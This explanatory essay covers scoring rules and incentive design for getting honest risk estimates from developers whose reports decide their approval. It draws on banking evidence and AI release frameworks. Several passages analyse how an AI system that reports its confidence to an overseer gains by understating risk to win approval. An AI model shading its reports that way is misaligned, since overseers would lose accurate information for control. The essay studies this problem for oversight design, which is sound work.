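# Getting honest risk estimates from developers whose forecasts decide their own approval

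## Why a developer's own risk estimate is hard to trust

Before a risky product goes into use, someone usually has to decide whether it is safe enough, often based partly on an estimate of how likely it is to cause serious harm. The people best placed to make that estimate tend to be the product's developers, who ran the tests, know which tests they skipped, and saw the failures that were never written up. But they also benefit from a low estimate, because it makes approval more likely.

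When a company asks a regulator for permission to release an AI system, or an engineering team asks its own company's safety committee to sign off, the developer who wants approval also supplies the risk estimate that the oversight body uses to decide. Statisticians have worked since about 1950 on scoring rules, which are payments that reward a forecaster for accuracy, and economists have studied what self-interested people will reveal under different rules. The two lines of work overlap less often than one might expect, because the theory of scoring rules mostly assumes that the forecaster does not care how the forecast is used. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), calls that assumption "patently false" in many settings, such as when a company asks a division head to forecast demand for a product that her own division would get to develop.

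### The basic model

The developer believes that deployment will cause harm with probability p. The oversight body sees only the developer's reported probability, r, and approves deployment if r is at or below a threshold t. Leaving aside any payment for accuracy, approval is worth B to the developer and refusal is worth nothing.

The oversight body sets the threshold t by weighing the benefit of a trouble-free deployment against the harm of a bad one. Suppose that, compared with refusal, a trouble-free deployment benefits the public by b and a harmful one harms it by L. Approving a developer with belief p is then worth (1 − p)b − pL on average, which is at or above zero as long as p is no higher than b/(b + L). The threshold t is this ratio, so setting it at 1% means judging the harm to be 99 times as bad as a trouble-free deployment is good.

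Suppose approval is worth B = $100 million to the developer, the threshold is t = 1%, and the developer believes that p = 3%. An oversight body that knew the developer's belief would refuse approval. The developer loses the $100 million if it reports 3% and gets it if it reports 1%.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a current version of this model in which the reporting party can be an AI system. The party states how confident it is that an action will succeed, and a human or institutional overseer decides whether to allow the action. A high report therefore wins approval, whereas a low one does when the report gives the probability of harm. The party is rewarded both for the accuracy of its report and for what the report authorises, but only the reward for accuracy encourages it to tell the truth. It helps to start with the case in which accuracy is not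 rewarded.

### What an unpaid report is worth

If nobody pays the developer for accuracy, it gets B when r is at or below t and nothing otherwise, whatever its belief p. Developers who believe the risk is 0.2%, 3% or 40% will therefore all report a number that passes. An oversight body that understands this learns nothing from the number.

Lowering the risk limit does not help, because if the approving body sets it at 0.1%, every developer reports 0.1%. Adjusting the estimates upward does not help either. Once developers know that the body multiplies every estimate by three, they lower theirs by another factor of three.

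The oversight body is left with only its prior beliefs about developers in general, so it has to treat them all alike and cannot use what each one knows. Suppose half of all developers believe the risk is 0.2% and the other half believe it is 3%. The average is 1.6%, which is above the threshold, so the body refuses everyone, including the half it would have wanted to approve. If nine in ten believe the risk is 0.2%, the average falls to 0.48% and the body approves everyone, including the tenth who believe it is 3%.

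Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that whether such a message is informative depends on what the speaker wants. In its example, a firm is about to hire Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only she knows whether her ability is high or low. At first, a low-ability Sally would hate the demanding job, so she has no reason to lie and the firm can simply ask her. Farrell and Rabin then change one number so that Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. The firm now learns nothing by asking, since she would claim high ability either way. A developer whose forecast decides its own approval has the same incentive, because it wants approval whether the risk is high or low.

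Few developers are indifferent to causing harm, so their interests usually conflict only partly with the regulator's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this case, in which a better-informed sender and a receiver have different but not opposite preferences. The sender in effect reveals only which interval its information falls into, and communication can be more precise the closer the two sides' preferences are. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands.) Farrell and Rabin explain that vagueness helps because, if the receiver only ever believes one of a few coarse claims, the smallest available exaggeration may be too big to tempt the sender.

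Applied to approvals, this gives the oversight body a little information. Suppose harm would cost the developer itself $2 billion in lost business. It then wants approval only if $100 million exceeds p × $2 billion, or p is below 5%. A developer who believes the risk is 8% would rather not deploy and has no reason to hide it. Developers who believe it is 3% or 0.2% both want approval, so they send the same message. From unpaid talk, the oversight body can therefore learn only whether a developer's estimate is above or below 5%, when it wanted to know whether the estimate is above or below 1%.

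Farrell and Rabin believe that people neither lie nor question one another as much as game theory suggests they should. Reluctance to lie probably makes an engineer more honest when they have to sign a document. It seems to have less effect on the estimated probability of a rare harm, because an organisation can lower its estimate from 3% to 1% through a series of individually defensible modelling choices, without anyone making a statement they would regard as a lie.

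Another option is to rely on evidence that the developer can withhold but cannot fake. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats this as a separate branch of the theory, usually called verifiable disclosure. Some of what a developer knows fits this description, such as test logs and incident records, but its estimate of the probability of harm does not. Even the eventual outcome of a single case cannot expose a false estimate. An honest developer who reports 1% will still see harm one time in a hundred, and a developer who believes 3% but reports 1% will see no harm 97 times in a hundred. An oversight body can, however, set payments in advance that depend on the outcome, so that a developer can expect to do worse financially by misreporting.

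### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule sets the forecaster's payment for each combination of report and outcome. The rule is proper if the forecaster's expected payment is highest when the report matches their belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that paying the forecaster $5 whatever happens is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report earns as much as any other, and that it gives no real incentive to be accurate.

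Many natural-looking payment rules are not proper. Suppose a developer reports a probability r of harm, and the oversight body pays in proportion to the probability the developer gave to what happened, which is r if there was harm and 1 − r if there was not. A developer who believes the risk is 3% expects 0.03r + 0.97(1 − r), or 0.97 − 0.94r, and does best by reporting zero, as does any developer whose belief is below one half. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject the counterpart of this linear score for continuous quantities, "despite its intuitive appeal".

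The best-known rule that works is one the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let y be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Under the Brier rule the developer receives −K(r − y)², where K, the score scale, is the amount of money that multiplies the score. (Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for both outcomes, harm and no harm, which only doubles every figure.) The payment is never positive, but the oversight body can add a fixed fee without changing the incentive.

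Here is the check for a developer who believes 3%, with K = $1 million and no interest in anything except its score:

| Report r | Payment if harm occurs | Payment if no harm occurs | Expected payment at p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$30,000 |
| 1% | −$980,100 | −$100 | −$29,500 |
| 3% | −$940,900 | −$900 | −$29,100 |
| 5% | −$902,500 | −$2,500 | −$29,500 |
| 10% | −$810,000 | −$10,000 | −$34,000 |

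Honest reporting gives the developer the highest expected payment whatever the numbers, because the expected payment equals −Kp(1 − p) − K(p − r)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the developer cannot change it. The second term, K(p − r)², is the amount the developer expects to lose by reporting r when it believes p. This loss is zero only when r = p, but it is small when p and r are both small, so a developer can understate the risk threefold and lose only $400.

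The other classical rule is logarithmic and goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. A developer who reports risk r receives K ln r if harm occurs and K ln(1 − r) if it does not. With K again set at $1 million, a developer who believes the risk is 3% but reports 1% loses about $13,200 in expected score, about 33 times as much as under the Brier rule. A developer who reports exactly zero and then causes harm owes an infinite amount, which no one can collect. Chen and colleagues leave the logarithmic rule out of their analysis because its scores have no lower limit.

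These two are members of a large family, and one picture describes the whole of it. Draw a horizontal axis running from 0 to 1 for the probability of harm, and above it any curve G that is bowl-shaped, or convex. When the developer reports r, lay a straight line against the bowl so that it touches the curve at r. The height of that line at the right-hand end, where harm is certain, is what the developer receives if harm occurs. Its height at the left-hand end is what the developer receives if there is no harm. In symbols, with G′ for the slope of the curve:

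- payment if harm occurs: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
- payment if no harm occurs: G(r) − rG′(r)

A developer who believes the probability is p expects a payment equal to the average of a line's two ends, weighted by p and 1 − p, which is the line's height at p. The developer therefore wants the line that is highest at p. Each line touches the bowl-shaped curve from below and lies under it everywhere else, so the highest line at p is the one that touches the curve there, and the developer gets that line by reporting p truthfully. The vertical gap at p between the curve and any other line is the expected payment lost by misreporting. If the curve has a straight stretch, all reports within that stretch share a line, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The flat $5 payment is the extreme case, where the whole curve is a horizontal line.

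Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function G. Plotted against the forecaster's belief p, the expected payment for each possible report is a straight line. Under a proper rule, an honest report earns the highest expected payment at every p. The honest forecaster's expected payment, G(p), therefore follows the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex. The Brier rule comes from G(p) = −Kp(1 − p) and the logarithmic rule from G(p) = K[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

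John McCarthy stated the general result in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Hendrickson and Buehler extended it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave the complete version. The paper also says that Savage used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971.

The shape of the bowl matters when an oversight body chooses a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 1989 result by Mark Schervish showing that a proper score is equivalent to a weighted collection of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own cut-off. Decisions carry more weight if their cut-offs are where the bowl bends sharply. The Brier bowl bends equally everywhere, while the logarithmic bowl bends more sharply towards the two ends. At a probability of 1%, the logarithmic bowl's curvature is about fifty times the Brier's,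 which is why the logarithmic score penalizes the same lie so much more. A body whose threshold is 1% therefore has some reason to want a rule that bends sharply there.

A strictly proper score gives the developer a reason to report what it believes, but that belief may be wrong if the developer tested carelessly. The score also gives the developer some reason to test better, since better-informed forecasts score higher on average. However, Chen and colleagues, like much of this literature, take the expert's beliefs as given and don't consider the effort or expense of improving them.

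### What the honesty guarantee assumes

The proof that honesty pays is short, and it goes through only under four conditions. Approval processes break every one of them.

The Brier rule reliably rewards honest reporting only if the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average payment and not about the spread. The payments with and without harm are equal only at a report of 50%, so a cautious forecaster moves its report toward 50% to narrow the gap between them. For example, a forecaster who receives $1 million minus a Brier penalty of up to $1 million, has no other wealth, and values each doubling of its money equally does best by reporting about 12% when it believes the risk is 3%. In an approval process, a penalty large enough to compete with a $100 million prize is also large enough to endanger a company, so the developer is unlikely to be risk-neutral. For a rare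 harm, caution pushes the reported risk up and the developer's interest in approval pushes it down, but there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel.

The forecaster must also be unable to affect the event. McCarthy stated in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays "can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). A developer, however, builds and maintains the system whose harm it forecasts, and the oversight body may respond to a worrying forecast by imposing safeguards that make the forecast wrong.

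Scoring a forecast also requires somebody to observe the outcome. Chen and colleagues describe a company that asks an expert how solar and wind investments would each turn out and then makes only one of them. The oversight body has the same problem, because after it refuses a deployment, nobody finds out whether that deployment would have caused harm.

Finally, the forecaster must have no stake in the decision. In an approval process, the developer's reported risk determines both its score and whether it gets approval. With the Brier rule at a scale of $1 million, the developer who believes the risk is 3% and reports 1% gives up $400 in expected score and gains an approval worth $100 million. An oversight body could ignore anyone with such a conflict, but Boutilier argues that decision makers often have to rely on experts who have a stake, particularly inside organisations.

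## What firms do when their own estimates set their obligations

The theory predicts that a forecaster with a stake in the decision will understate risk, but not by how much. The best measurements come from banking, where regulators let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's does. Banks tend to regard it as more expensive than borrowing, so a lower risk estimate saves them money.

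Banks face a similar temptation to developers to underestimate risk, but each small reduction in a bank's estimate lowers its obligations a little, even if the estimate doesn't cross a threshold. Banks also make thousands of these forecasts and learn the outcomes within a year or less, so researchers can compare what banks reported with what happened.

### The same borrower, with and without a stake

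Until 2007, German banks held capital against a corporate loan at a fixed rate. An international agreement called Basel II then allowed a bank to base that capital on its own estimate of the probability that the borrower would default within a year, once the supervisor had approved the bank's model. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years, and banks also reported estimates for the portfolios still awaiting approval. During those years, a bank's estimates therefore set the capital requirement for only some of its loans.

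Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. Their data cover nearly 300,000 yearly observations of loans from 2008 to 2012:

| | Average estimated probability of default | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate sets the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate has no effect on capital | 2.62% | 2.17% |

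The banks underestimated defaults on loans where their estimates affected their capital requirements, and overestimated defaults on other loans. The two groups of loans might have had different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks were forecasting the same event, because loan contracts usually treat a firm's default on one loan as a default on all its loans. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than the others.

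Banks understated default probabilities most for the loans where doing so saved the most capital. Required capital rises steeply with the estimated default probability at first and then flattens, so taking a tenth of a percentage point off a safe borrower's estimate saves more capital than taking it off a risky one's. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, since loans whose estimates are too low tend to end up in the bottom group. But honest errors should also make estimates in the top group too high, and defaults there were still 1.2 times the reported rate. Had the banks used actual default rates, they would have had to hold €34.7 billion (76%) more capital against the unsecured part of these loans.

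Banks did all this under supervision. They had to use a model internally for three years before a supervisor would approve it, and then had to validate it every year. The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. The estimates were therefore too low but still informative, unlike an unpaid and unchecked report, which every developer sets just under the threshold.

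Banks also shaded their estimates where supervisors were least likely to notice. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly. But the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than the estimates for loans made in the year before it.

Behn and colleagues think the banks knew their reported estimates understated the risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans whose reported risk was lower, even when lending to the same firm. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records and could do so for only 11,759 observations.

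The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud and discuss several other explanations. One is that regulators discouraged banks from overriding an approved model, so banks had to keep using estimates they knew were outdated. However, banks with more freedom to set their own inputs showed a wider gap between required capital and actual losses, although the data were too noisy for a firm statistical test. Another explanation is a winner's curse. If the bank with the most optimistic estimate tends to win the borrower's business, the loans on its books will look safer than they are, even if every bank estimates honestly.

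### Several banks rating one loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for the same behaviour among banks that had lent jointly to one borrower. They used data that US regulators collect on large shared loans, for which fifteen very large banks reported their own default estimates between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median.

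On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. The banks with less capital gave the lower estimates, so differences between the banks' models may not fully explain the disagreement. A main capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans whose typical estimate was 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks was as large as one percentage point.

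Plosser and Santos tested innocent explanations for the link between low capital and low risk estimates. Poor modelling skill should produce errors in both directions. A relaxed attitude to risk should make a bank's estimates consistently low, but the same bank's estimates were lower when its own capital ratio was lower. The link also does not seem to come from banks joining only the loans they consider unusually safe, because it was just as strong among new loans that the bank itself had arranged, where it had other reasons to take part. It was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where outsiders know more and a bank has less room for judgement.

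The study compares the banks' estimates with one another and not with actual defaults, so it shows which banks gave lower estimates but not which were right. Some of the fifteen banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital, so their reason to develop favourable models was less immediate than the German banks' was.

The German and American results differ on where the shading is worst. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, whereas Plosser and Santos found that capital mattered most for estimates of the riskiest third. Both studies explain their results by the same curved formula. Behn and colleagues argue that a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos argue that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Part of the difference comes from the units, since lowering every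 estimate by a quarter takes more percentage points off a risky borrower's estimate. Still, the formula is weak support for either result because it can explain both. The link between shading and scarce capital is firmer because both studies found it.

### Backtesting as a penalty for inaccuracy

Plosser and Santos note that the rules specified no penalty for a loan model that performed badly. Regulators did specify one for models of banks' trading risk. A bank reports its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and this figure helps determine how much capital it must hold. A day with a larger loss is called a breach, and comparing past reports with actual losses is called backtesting.

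The Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors from many countries, sets the standard. The version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* that took effect in January 2023 multiplies a bank's capital charge by a number that depends on its breaches over the past 250 trading days:

| Breaches | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
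| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

A supervisor can also forbid a bank in the red zone to use its model at all.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understated their trading risk despite an earlier version of this penalty with the same zones. They gathered 497 quarterly observations of 16 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013 and counted the breaches. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger value at risk, but if that figure is accurate, the bank should still have a breach on one day in a hundred, or about 0.63 per quarter.

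The banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, so they did not understate their risk overall. They averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, which suggests they were cautious, but 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's capital, measured as equity relative to assets, was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. Begley and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to understating value at risk by about 20%.

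Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the line between the green and amber zones. A bank with four to eight breaches in the last three quarters can expect to enter the amber zone and face extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another breach. Such banks averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The researchers argue that incentives change suddenly at this line but model quality does not. However, only 24 observations fall on the amber side, and a model that has just failed several times in a crisis may well fail again. When the researchers excluded the crisis and controlled for fixed differences between banks and quarters, they could no longer distinguish the effect of capital from zero.

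The penalty for underestimating risk is weak. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a bank with an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more breaches in a year, which would take it out of the green zone. A bank whose risk estimate is so low that it breaches twice as often as it should has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The guidance says the higher multiplier should be just large enough to bring an inaccurate model back up to the standard. A bank that gets caught therefore has to make up the missing capital from then on, with little extra as punishment.

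A bank can lower its capital charge by understating its risk, according to a rough calculation from the committee's probabilities. Suppose that trading results follow a bell curve and that the capital charge equals reported risk times the multiplier. A bank that reports a figure about 12% too low would then expect twice as many breaches as an accurate bank. Weighting each multiplier by its probability gives this bank an average multiplier of 1.66, against 1.53 for an accurate bank. Its average charge per unit of true risk is 0.88 × 1.66, or about 1.47, nearly 4% less than the accurate bank's 1.53. If a bank understates its risk so heavily that it breaches on one day in twenty, its charge is about 8.5% lower than the accurate bank's, because the multiplier stops rising at 2.00. Once the multiplier reaches that limit, only closer scrutiny and the threat of losing the model can deter the bank.

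The calculation leaves out timing, which weakens the penalty further. Begley and colleagues point out that by underreporting its risk, a bank saves capital immediately, when capital may be scarce, and is penalized later, if at all. They suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital is. They also suggest comparing each bank's breaches with other banks' in the same quarter, so that a shock to the whole market is not mistaken for dishonesty.

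Behn and colleagues describe a different remedy in the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, which raised the minimum default probability that a bank may use and limited how far its own models can reduce its required capital below the standard amount. Both measures restrict what a bank can gain from a low estimate, even if regulators don't detect it.

### Who judges the risk of an AI release

In banking, a formula turns the reported number into an obligation, but no comparable rule turns an AI company's estimated probability of harm into permission to release a model. The leading companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is whether a model could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon.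 An internal group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also leave the choice and interpretation of tests mostly to the company.

People decide what the test scores mean in this process. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. This cautious choice required extra safeguards but did not prevent the release.

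Companies also publish broader risk reports. In one, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The evaluation group METR published a review of that judgement in October 2026. A verdict of "low" or "below the threshold" is harder to check than a default probability of 0.38%. In terms of the basic model, the company announces only that r is at or below t, and under its own framework it also chose t.

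The law requires somewhat more. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, whose safety chapter comes closest to requiring a numerical probability of harm. Companies that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model. They may give the estimate as a percentage range or as a label such as "moderate". Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. It must report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release,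 but it doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

Large developers can comply with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, without giving a probability. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

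The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An estimate that fell from 3% to 1% through a series of defensible modelling choices would probably be excused. Even the maximum fine is small compared with an approval worth $100 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have been the first to apply this qualitative approval threshold. The version agreed with the governor instead follows California's disclosure approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later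 ones.

### How far the bank evidence carries over

The bank studies make it hard to believe that professional staff and an approved method are enough to keep a firm's estimates unbiased when it has a stake in the result. They also suggest that estimates are most likely to be skewed where the firm most needs a favourable number and where outsiders are least able to check it. An AI developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe is much harder to check than a bank's estimate of a borrower's default probability.

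German banks understated their risk estimates by about a quarter, but the size of that bias does not carry over to AI developers, so it would not justify an oversight body raising every developer's estimate by a third. A bank saves a little with each small cut to its estimate, whereas a developer facing a threshold gains nothing until its estimate is low enough for approval. With a threshold of 1%, a developer that believes the risk is 1.1% needs to lower its estimate by about a tenth, and one that believes the risk is 3% needs to lower it by two thirds. Other differences could make developers' bias larger or smaller than banks'. AI developers have fewer outcomes to contradict them, which should encourage understatement, but a catastrophe would hurt a developer far more than one bad loan hurts a bank.

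Nobody can yet repeat the German study on AI companies, because it needed thousands of observed defaults, but parts of the method would still work. Several companies could assess the same model, as the American banks assessed the same loan. An oversight body could vary the assessor's incentives, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, or check whether a company's estimates fall when it most needs a release, such as just after a competitor's launch.

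Without such comparisons, a low estimate may be an honest mistake. Testers who miss some of a model's capabilities will underestimate its risk. Approving models because their estimates are low also favors underestimates, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose ten models each carry a 2% risk, and ten honest teams produce estimates scattered between 0.5% and 8%. If an oversight body sets a threshold of 1%, every model it approves will have at least twice the reported risk.

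An honest underestimate of risk is as dangerous to the public as a dishonest one, but a developer who believes an estimate that is too low will report it under any scoring rule.

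## How an approval stake distorts a proper score

Scoring rules are meant to make deliberate understatement unprofitable, though they cannot correct honest mistakes. When the same report also decides an approval, the rules succeed only if a false report lowers the developer's expected score by more than the approval is worth.

### The price of a passing report

Suppose the oversight body pays the developer by the Brier rule and approves every report at or below the threshold t. A developer whose belief p is above t can report honestly, which earns the best expected score but loses the approval. Or it can report some lower r that passes and gain B, at an expected cost of K(p − r)². That cost grows with the size of the lie, so the cheapest report that passes is t itself. The developer therefore understates its risk whenever

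B > K(p − t)²

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive this condition in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* for AI agents that state their confidence before acting. They assume that the agent receives a score whatever the decision, but a refused deployment normally has no outcome to score.

In the running example, approval is worth $100 million, the threshold is 1% and the developer believes the risk is 3%. Reporting 1% costs the developer 0.02² × K, or 0.0004K. K has to be $250 billion, or 2,500 times the value of the approval, for that cost to reach $100 million.

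Under the logarithmic rule, the cost of reporting t is K[p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))]. For the same developer, that cost is about 0.0132K, so K has to be about $7.6 billion, or 76 times the value of the approval.

A smaller K deters only developers who believe the risk is much higher. This table gives the highest belief at which a developer still gains by reporting 1%:

| Score scale K | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
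|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 36% |
| $1 billion | 33% | 8% |
| $10 billion | 11% | 2.7% |
| $100 billion | 4.2% | 1.5% |

With the Brier rule and K at $100 million, even a developer certain that its product will cause harm does better by reporting a 1% risk, because the lie costs it $98 million and gets it an approval worth $100 million.

A score that is too small to prevent lying still makes reports more informative than they would be with no score. Developers who believe the risk is below the 1% bar report what they believe, because they pass anyway, and those who understate their risk all report exactly 1%. A report of 0.2% is therefore credible, but a report of 1% could come from a developer who believes the risk is much higher. An oversight body can use this pattern by setting its bar at what Lovén and Tarkoma call the reserve report, which is stricter than the bar it actually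 wants.

### Why the logarithmic rule needs a smaller scale

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly in their penalties when harm occurs. The Brier penalty is then 0.94K for a report of 3% and 0.98K for a report of 1%, which are nearly the same because both forecasts were almost as wrong as possible. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference between the penalties depends on the ratio of the two reports, so the developer who reported 1% loses K ln 3, or about 1.1K, more than the one who reported 3%.

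*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a general way to compare the rules. The expected loss in score from a small misreport is about half the squared gap between report and belief, multiplied by the curvature of the bowl-shaped function from which the score is derived. With K set to 1, that curvature is 2 everywhere for the Brier rule and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic rule, which is about 100 at a probability of 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

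The Brier rule's disadvantage therefore grows as harm becomes rarer. If the threshold were 0.1% and the developer believed the risk was 0.3%, K would have to be 250,000 times B under the Brier rule, 100 times as large as before. Under the logarithmic rule, K would have to be about 770 times B, ten times as large as before.

The same weakness appears when the Brier score is used to rank forecasts. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that a forecast of zero beats, on average, any forecast more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* gives an example in which an event happens one time in ten and a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of 25%. A developer that declares its product perfectly safe can therefore outscore one that overestimates a small risk by 2.5 times. Under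 the logarithmic rule, the forecast of zero would be the worst possible.

### How much money has to depend on the report

The gap between $250 billion and $7.6 billion overstates the logarithmic rule's advantage, because a developer would owe much of the Brier penalty even if it reported honestly. With K at $250 billion, a developer whose product causes harm owes about $235 billion if it reported 3% and $245 billion if it reported 1%. Only the difference of $9.8 billion discourages the lie. With the logarithmic rule and K at $7.6 billion, the penalties are about $27 billion and $35 billion, a difference of about $8.3 billion.

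An oversight body could refund the part of the penalty common to both reports. MacKay notes that a score can include a payment that depends on the event but not on the forecast. This refund would preserve the developer's incentive to report honestly but weaken its incentive to prevent harm.

No proper rule can greatly reduce the difference between the penalties for reporting 1% and 3%. Suppose that, if harm occurs, a developer who reported 1% pays X more than one who reported 3%. Under a proper rule, a developer who believes the risk is 1% must not gain by reporting 3%, so the 1% report has to earn at least X/99 more when no harm occurs. A developer who believes the risk is 3% then expects to lose at most 0.03X − 0.97X/99, or 2X/99, by reporting 1%. For that loss to reach $100 million, X has to be at least $4.95 billion.

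The best possible rule could thus roughly halve the sums that the two classical rules put at risk, but an amount about 50 times the value of the approval would still have to depend on the number the developer reported. Many companies could not pay that much, and a company that would go bankrupt before paying the full penalty has less reason to fear it.

### Developers just above the threshold

No finite K makes every developer honest. Under the Brier rule, a developer gains by reporting t if it believes the risk is between t and t + √(B/K). Quadrupling K only halves that range. To deter a developer who believes the risk is 1.1% from reporting t, K would have to be a million times B, or $100 trillion. Under the logarithmic rule, K would have to be about $2 trillion.

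Changing the scoring rule does not solve this. In general, the extra penalty X must be at least B(1 − t)/(p − t), which grows without limit as p approaches t. For a developer who believes the risk is 1.1%, X must be at least $99 billion. A developer just above the threshold can gain the full value of approval by understating the risk slightly, and under any proper rule with finite payments, doing so reduces its expected payment very little.

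These small lies do relatively little damage, however. Boutilier observes that a decision maker is indifferent between the two decisions at the threshold, so a mistake close to it does little harm. With a threshold of 1%, approving a developer who believes the risk is 1.1% leaves the public worse off by a tenth of the benefit of a trouble-free deployment. Approving one who believes it is 3% leaves the public worse off by twice that benefit, or 20 times as much. An oversight body that could afford a large enough K might therefore tolerate the developers who remain dishonest. But even with a K of $1 billion, developers would still understate risks of up to 33% under the Brier rule and 8% under the logarithmic one.

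### Approval rules without a known threshold

A sharp threshold gives some developers a large reward for a small lie, so an oversight body might try to blur the threshold. Boutilier considers keeping the decision rule secret and leaving the decision partly to chance. He concludes that both can reduce the incentive to misreport but not remove it.

The two methods look much alike to a developer, because a lower report raises its chance of approval under both. Suppose it thinks a secret threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 10%. Each percentage point it cuts from its report then adds ten percentage points to its chance of approval, which is worth $10 million.

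Let a(r) be the chance of approval after report r. Under the Brier rule, and leaving out the part of the score that it cannot influence, the developer chooses r to maximise

−K(r − p)² + B × a(r)

At the best report, the gain from lowering r slightly further equals the cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r − p = B × a′(r) / 2K

where a′ is the slope of the approval rule. The slope is negative, because a higher reported risk lowers the chance of approval, so the report is lower than the belief. Lovén and Tarkoma give the version for other scores. For small distortions, r − p is approximately the slope of the approval rule times the stake, divided by the curvature of the score:

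r − p ≈ B × a′(p) / G″(p)

Here G is the bowl-shaped function behind the score, including the scale K. In the example, the slope is −10. If K is $100 billion, a developer who believes the risk is 3% reports 2.5% under the Brier rule and about 2.97% under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule's curvature at 3% is 17 times as large as the Brier rule's.

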